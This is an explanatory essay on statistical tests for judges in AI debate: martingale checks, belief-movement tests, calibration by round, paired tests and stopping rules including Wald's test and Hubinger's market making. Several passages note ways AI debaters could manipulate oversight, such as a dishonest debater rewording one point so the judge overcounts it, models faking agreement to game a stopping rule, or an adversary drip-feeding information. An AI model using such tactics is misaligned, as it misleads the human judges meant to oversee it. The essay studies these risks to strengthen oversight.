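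The property applies to a side chosen in advance, such as answer A or the debater who speaks first, but not to the correct answer, because the judge doesn't know which one that is. In the following example, A and B are equally likely to be correct, and the next speech favours the correct answer three times out of four.

| What happens | Probability | Credence in A | Credence in the correct answer |
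|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct, speech favours A | 3/8 | .75 | .75 |
| A is correct, speech favours B | 1/8 | .25 | .25 |
| B is correct, speech favours B | 3/8 | .25 | .75 |
| B is correct, speech favours A | 1/8 | .75 | .25 |
| Average | | .50 | .625 |

The average credence in A stays at .50, while the average credence in the correct answer rises from .50 to .625, so the two averages need different tests. If researchers assign the labels at random and the average credence in A climbs from .50 to .58 over three rounds, the judge is biased towards that label. The average credence in the correct answer should climb, and if it stays flat, the judge learned nothing from the speeches on average.

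A martingale in the second plot therefore means that the debate is not moving the judge toward the truth on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a model by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which several agents discuss a question and each agent's credence in the correct answer is a martingale, so discussion neither helps nor hurts on average. Suppose an agent's beliefs are like an urn of 10 balls, 6 of which stand for the correct answer, and a neighbour with the same beliefs adds a ball for the answer it gives. The expected share of correct balls is .6 × 7/11 + .4 × 6/11, which is still .6. The share rises on average only if something favours correct contributions, for example if agents give more weight to confident neighbours and those neighbours are more often right.

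### Does the judge move more than it learns?

A judge's average credence in answer A can stay flat from turn to turn even when its individual credences swing wildly, because the upward and downward swings cancel out. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test that detects such swings. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty at a credence of p as p(1 − p), which is .25 at p = .5 and zero at certainty. For an ideal judge, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

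| Credences | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| .5, .7, .6, .8 | .04 + .01 + .04 = .09 | .25 − .16 = .09 |
| .5, .9, .3, .8 | .16 + .36 + .25 = .77 | .25 − .16 = .09 |

Both judges end up equally certain, but the one in the second row changes its mind far more on the way. This alone doesn't make it irrational, because the equality holds only on average. An ideal judge may hear strong evidence for one side and then for the other, but it shouldn't change its mind this much in debate after debate.

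In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a judge starts at .5 and receives two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the correct answer three times out of four. In five cases out of eight, both pieces favour the same side, and the judge ends 90% sure of it. Movement is then .085, and uncertainty falls by .16. In the other three cases, the evidence conflicts and the judge returns to .5, with movement of .125 and no reduction in uncertainty. Across all eight cases, movement and the reduction in uncertainty both average exactly .10.

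The proof takes one line of algebra. When a credence moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

An ideal judge's expected q equals p, so the expected difference is zero. The difference is positive when the credence moves towards .5 and negative when it moves away. Too much movement therefore suggests that the judge overreacts to new evidence or forgets old evidence, and too little suggests that it underreacts or favours what it already believes. A judge that follows Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model and swings between .71 and .29 adds about .18 of movement with every speech without becoming more certain.

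The formula also shows that at p = .5 the difference is zero, whatever the judge does next. Human judges usually start a debate near .5, so one can learn almost nothing from the test about how they respond to the opening speeches. If every judge jumped from .5 to .75 in favour of the first speaker, only the plot for a fixed side would show it.

Researchers calculate the difference for every step in every debate and divide the average by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 is statistically significant. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about 34 debates like the one in the first row. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because movement and uncertainty are the same whichever answer p refers to. Debates that the judge ends early don't bias the test, provided the decision to stop depends only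 on what the judge has already heard.

Random noise is a bigger problem for model judges. If each recorded credence contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise adds an average of 2σ² of excess movement per step. With eight votes and a true share of 70%, the variance is .7 × .3 / 8 = .026, so noise adds about .05 per step, more than half the total movement in the first path. Researchers can reduce the noise by taking more votes, or measure it by rerunning the judge on the same prefix and then subtract its effect.

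People also tend to change their beliefs too much. In a 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin analysed how more than 3,000 forecasters updated their predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, far more than plausible reporting errors would produce. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so some human judges may be more volatile than others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Dividing a debate into many short speeches could therefore make human judges more volatile even if the content stayed the same.

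A judge can pass the movement test and still be wrong. A judge that never leaves .5 passes because it has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, and one that reasons consistently from false assumptions may pass too. Researchers who know the correct answers can make the test stricter by adding the right one to the end of each path as a final credence of 1 or 0. Suppose a judge ends each of 100 debates 90% sure of its answer and is right in 70 of them. The last step then adds average movement of .25 but reduces uncertainty by only .09, which shows that the judge is overconfident.

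### Can the current credence predict the next change?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the martingale property with a regression:

change in credence = a + M × current credence.

The Martingale Score, M, should be zero for an ideal judge, because the judge's current credence should not predict how the next one will differ from it. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that credences tend to move back towards the middle.

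The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether to accept scientific papers. Each model either reasoned alone, step by step, or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o read each step and estimated the belief it expressed. Combining the six models, three kinds of task and three system prompts gave 54 scores for solitary reasoning and 54 for debate.

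| | Reasoning alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 15 of 18 significantly positive | None of 18 significant |
| ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 significantly positive | 4 of 18 significantly positive |
| Paper decisions | 15 of 18 significantly positive | 11 of 18 significantly positive |

Debate seems to have reduced entrenchment on forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative, but it often increased entrenchment on paper decisions. The highest score, .25, came from copies of Llama 4 Maverick debating papers, even though the prompt encouraged critical thinking. At that rate, a credence of .8 changes by .125 more at the next step than a credence of .3. The debate scores were also less precise. A debate score of .094 on ChangeMyView wasn't significant, while a score of .012 for solitary forecasting was, so there may be real entrenchment in some of the cases with insignificant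 results.

Forecasts were less accurate in the set-ups with scores further from zero. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's merit. If the link holds for debate judges, the score could be a warning sign on questions with no known answer. But GPT-4o was estimating beliefs from the text, whereas a debate judge gives its own verdict on two assigned sides. Noise also lowers the score, because a credence that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time. A noisy judge can therefore look less entrenched than it is.

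Models break the rule in ways other than entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which modern language models violated the martingale property even in controlled experiments with artificial data that involved no opinions.

### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Researchers need the correct answers to show that a judge is converging on the truth. Even then, the most obvious measure, the judge's average credence in the correct answer, can mislead them. Suppose a judge favours the correct answer in the same 80 of 100 debates after round 1 and after round 3, but its confidence in whichever answer it favours rises from 70% to 95%. Its average credence in the correct answer then rises from 62% to 77%, although no verdict has improved.

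Calibration by round exposes the problem. For each round separately, researchers compare the judge's confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average credence in the correct answer | .62 | .77 |
| Confidence in the favoured answer | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .170 | .183 |

This judge was 10 points underconfident after round 1 and 15 points overconfident after round 3. Pooling the two rounds would give an average confidence of 82.5% and an accuracy of 80%, making the judge look well calibrated. The Brier score gets slightly worse because the judge is much more confident in its 20 wrong verdicts after round 3.

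These comparisons need many debates. With 100 verdicts and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, and it is larger within each band if researchers divide the verdicts by the judge's confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. A study with 100 questions can detect the 15-point gap in this example, but not a 5-point gap.

Researchers can also fit a line to the judge's credence in the correct answer:

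credence = a + b × round.

The slope b is the average gain per round. The usual formula for its standard error assumes that the data points are independent, but credences from the same debate are not. A question that is easy after round 1 will probably still be easy after round 3. If a judge gives four credences on each of 200 questions, the 800 data points come from only 200 independent questions. Statisticians deal with this by treating each question as a cluster.

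When every debate has the same number of rounds, a simple way to do this is to calculate a slope for each question and test whether the average slope differs from zero. For the four invented debates in which the judge's mean credence rose from .50 to .625, the slopes are .135, .075, −.085 and .035. The average slope is .04 per round, with a standard error of .046, so these four debates give no good evidence of progress.

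A human judge usually decides several debates, so the analysis also has to allow for differences between judges. When Michael and colleagues compared formats, they let both overall accuracy and the effect of each format vary by judge. They found no clear evidence that the choice of story or question strongly affected the outcome. In experiments with a single model judge and hundreds of questions, results cluster mainly by question.

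Fitting a straight line also means assuming that every round helps equally. Estimating the change in each round separately can show, for example, that all the improvement came in round 2. Neither method distinguishes growing knowledge from growing overconfidence, so researchers should report calibration alongside the slope.

### Comparing short and long versions of the same debate

The question of whether extra rounds correct more verdicts than they spoil has a simple test. Researchers have the judge decide the same questions after a short and a long version of the debate, and count the verdicts that change in each direction. Questions on which both verdicts are right or both are wrong say nothing about which length is better, so McNemar's test ignores them. If b verdicts change from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the test statistic is

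(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With small counts, an exact version works like testing whether a coin is fair.

Suppose the extra rounds correct 8% of verdicts and spoil 4%, a net gain of 4 percentage points. With 200 questions, we would expect 16 corrected verdicts and 8 spoiled ones. The statistic is 64/24 = 2.7, which isn't significant. With 590 questions, we would expect about 47 and 24, and the statistic rises to about 7.5.

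The required number of questions depends on the power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. If D is the share of verdicts that change and d is the net gain, 80% power requires about

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

questions. For D = .12 and d = .04, n is about 590. Two separate sets of questions, one for short debates and one for long ones, would need about 1,740 questions each to detect a rise from 75% to 79%. Pairing is more efficient because differences in difficulty between questions no longer matter.

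By this calculation, a paired test on 400 questions, the number Khan and colleagues used to compare one to six rounds, would have a 64% chance of detecting such a gain. With the 128 questions per task in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the chance would be about 26%. A statistically insignificant result from a sample of that size therefore doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

Random changes in a model's output make the test less sensitive. If they switch another 4% of verdicts from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, the net gain is still 4 points, but the study needs about 980 questions. Researchers can reduce this noise by taking the majority of several verdicts at each length. They can also run the judge twice on the short version of the debate to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

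### Is another round worth its price?

Even if longer debates help on average, a particular debate may not need another round. Under the logarithmic scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, a judge can compare the expected benefit of a round with its charge of 0.05 bits. A judge whose credence is .8 expects a score of

.8 × log₂(.8) + .2 × log₂(.2) = −.722

if it stops now. The benefit of continuing depends on how far the next round might move it.

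| Possible effect of the next round | Expected score before the charge | Gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence becomes .90 (chance 2/3) or .60 (chance 1/3) | −.636 | .086 bits | Continue |
| Credence becomes .85 or .75 (equal chances) | −.711 | .011 bits | Stop |

In both rows, the expected credence is still .8, as the martingale property requires. A round is valuable because it could change the judge's credence a lot, not because the judge expects to become more convinced of the answer it already favours. The second row is more realistic if the debaters have started repeating themselves.

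Looking only one round ahead can make a judge stop too soon. Suppose the next round will consist of accusations that leave the judge's credence at .8, and the round after it will settle them, moving the credence to .95 with probability 4/5 or to .20 with probability 1/5. A judge who looks one round ahead sees no gain and stops, even though the two rounds together would gain .35 bits, more than their total charge of .10. This could realistically happen in a debate, because a misleading rebuttal may need an answer before the judge can benefit from either speech.

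The calculation can also stop on a wrong answer when the judge is well calibrated. Such a judge who stops at a credence of .8 will be wrong in one debate out of five, and the rule allows those errors because correcting them would take more rounds than the expected gain justifies. Overconfidence makes the errors more common. Above a credence of about 99.5%, the judge would expect even a round that revealed the truth to provide less than .05 bits of information, too little to justify holding it. If a judge that confident is right only 88% of the time, it will refuse rounds that would be well worth holding.

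### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. After each observation, the tester adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The test ends when the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α) or falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the acceptable rates of the two kinds of error. With both at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94.

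If a judge starts at .5 and updates by Bayes' rule, the total is the log-odds of its credence, so +2.94 corresponds to 95% and −2.94 to 5%. Wald's rule then means ending the debate when the judge is 95% sure of either answer. Under the test's assumptions, at most about 5% of those verdicts will be wrong.

The assumptions are easy to break. Suppose the dishonest debater has a quotation that should raise the judge's credence in that debater's answer from 50% to 75%. If the debater rewords the same point in the next two speeches and the judge counts it as new evidence each time, the credence rises to 90% and then 96%. The judge then stops, although the evidence justifies only 75%.

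In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) applied Wald's test to discussions among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no assigned sides. After each round, another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 scored how closely they agreed, from 0 to 1, and the test, applied to this score, determined whether the discussion continued.

In Morandi's worked example, scores average .67 when the models have reached agreement and .37 when they haven't. A score of .85 adds 4.71 to the total, enough to stop after one round and accept the group's answer. A score of .20 subtracts 3.93, so the discussion ends without agreement. A score of .60 adds .90, so it would take four such rounds to reach the limit.

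For the real discussions, Morandi set the likelihoods using 40 questions with known answers per task, so that the test would distinguish correct agreement from other outcomes. The table compares the test with a majority vote without discussion and with a fixed five rounds of discussion, on about 200 questions per task.

| Task | Method | Average rounds | Model calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
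| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Vote | 1 | 3 | 99.0% |
| | Five rounds | 5 | 15 | 99.0% |
| | Wald's test | 1.01 | 4.06 | 97.0% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Vote | 1 | 3 | 94.4% |
| | Five rounds | 5 | 15 | 93.8% |
| | Wald's test | 7.99 | 31.96 | 94.2% |

On mathematics, the test nearly always stopped the discussion after one round. On the exam questions, the discussion almost always ran to the limit of eight rounds because the agreement score carried no useful information, averaging .93 when the group's final answer was right and .95 when it was wrong. Morandi regards the long discussions as a correct warning that the score couldn't distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. But the long discussions were expensive, and a plain vote was as accurate as either form of discussion.

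None of the differences in accuracy is significant. Morandi calculated a margin of error of about 4.4 points as if each method had answered different questions. All three attempted the same questions, so a paired test would have been more suitable, but with so few errors it would have had little statistical power.

This rule can end on a wrong answer whenever the models confidently agree on one in the first round. Morandi also warns that a model could game the rule with answers that only look like agreement, but did not test this. Debaters with assigned sides never agree, so the rule would have to use the judge's credence instead. It would then depend on how well calibrated the judge is while one debater is trying to mislead them.

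### Stopping when the verdicts settle

A simpler rule ends the debate when the verdict stops changing. In Morandi's simulations, stopping once two successive agreement scores were within .05 of each other identified the true state of the discussion 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Wald's test was right 98.3% of the time and used fewer than half as many rounds. The comparison puts the simpler rule at a disadvantage, because the simulated scores were independent draws that never stabilized. Still, it illustrates that two similar scores may both be misleading.

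*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) develops a more careful version for panels of judges. Seven copies of a model judge a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers count how many of the seven are correct on each question and fit a smooth distribution to the counts. They compare this distribution with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. When the gap stays below .05 for two rounds in a row, discussion stops on all questions at once.

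Requiring the gap to stay below .05 for two rounds proved useful. On one set of questions, the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below .05 by round 3, rose again, and settled only from round 6. Across several models and six sets of questions, the rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten.

The rule is therefore good at predicting the panel's verdict after ten rounds, but that verdict may be wrong. On JudgeBench, a test in which models compare pairs of answers, most panels had either seven correct judges or none after two rounds, and those with none were just as stable as those with seven. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, a majority vote of seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B was right 81.8% of the time. Discussion lowered this to 74.0%, or to 73.7% when the stability rule was used to decide when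 to stop.

A stable distribution can also hide unstable panels. If ten panels switch from seven correct judges to none while ten others switch the opposite way, the distribution stays the same. Because Hu and colleagues count correct judges, their rule also requires the correct answers, which aren't available when people would most want to use debate. Counting votes for a fixed side would remove the need for those answers, but it would show only that the votes had settled, not that they were correct.

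A steady credence from a single judge may only mean that nobody has produced the decisive evidence yet. In Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 consultancy about Pashkov, a rule that stopped after three similar credences would have ended the session at .50, just before the judge jumped to .99.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes a form of debate with two models. The predictor estimates the probability that a human will answer "yes" after hearing all the arguments. The adversary looks for the argument that will move the human furthest from that estimate. The predictor then makes a new estimate, the adversary presents another argument, and they continue until the estimates stop changing.

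The name comes from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects the probability of an event. Here the predictor's estimate acts as the price, and the adversary is rewarded for finding an argument that changes it. If the estimate stays stable when the adversary can say anything, then in theory no further argument would change the human's mind. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. A well-trained predictor would immediately give the estimate that the human would settle on after the whole exchange.

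For this to work, the adversary must care only about the effect of its next argument. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. That would lengthen the debate and could make the estimates look stable while important evidence was still missing.

Some questions may take very long to settle. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a human who can look at only one coin at a time and must estimate how many of a large number landed heads. The human counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half the remaining coins are heads. Each coin the adversary reveals shifts the estimate by half a coin, so the estimate could keep moving until the human has seen them all. Other questions may never settle, because for every answer there is some argument that would make the human abandon it. A commenter also asks what the predictor would do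 with a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training. The commenter compares this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger replies that the answer depends on how neural networks generalize, which nobody really knows.

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small working version of the procedure without the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran it on five sets of factual and ethical questions, also without training, and used a language model in place of the human. The same model made the predictions and argued against them. The exchange ended when the last three predictions were within .20 of one another, or after ten predictions.

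The results varied with the model. Qwen3 8B's final predictions were 11 to 18 percentage points more accurate than its first ones, depending on the question set. The larger gpt-oss-20B became less accurate on four of the five sets, by up to 3 points. Llama 3 70B gained 17 points on questions about common misconceptions but lost more than a point on each of the two sets from the ETHICS benchmark. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the opposing arguments without a comparison in which the model simply reconsidered its answer.

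Gho and colleagues' stopping rule is also loose. It counts predictions of .60, .50 and .40 as settled, although the prediction has just crossed .50 and may still be changing. An adversary that shifted the prediction by .10 each time could end the exchange before anyone challenged its arguments. Gho and colleagues assumed that both participants acted in good faith, and they did not test a deceptive one.

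Even with a stricter threshold, the predictor's estimate could settle on the wrong answer. Hubinger accepts that a human might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every possible reply. In that case, the predictor would correctly predict the human's final belief, but that belief would be false.
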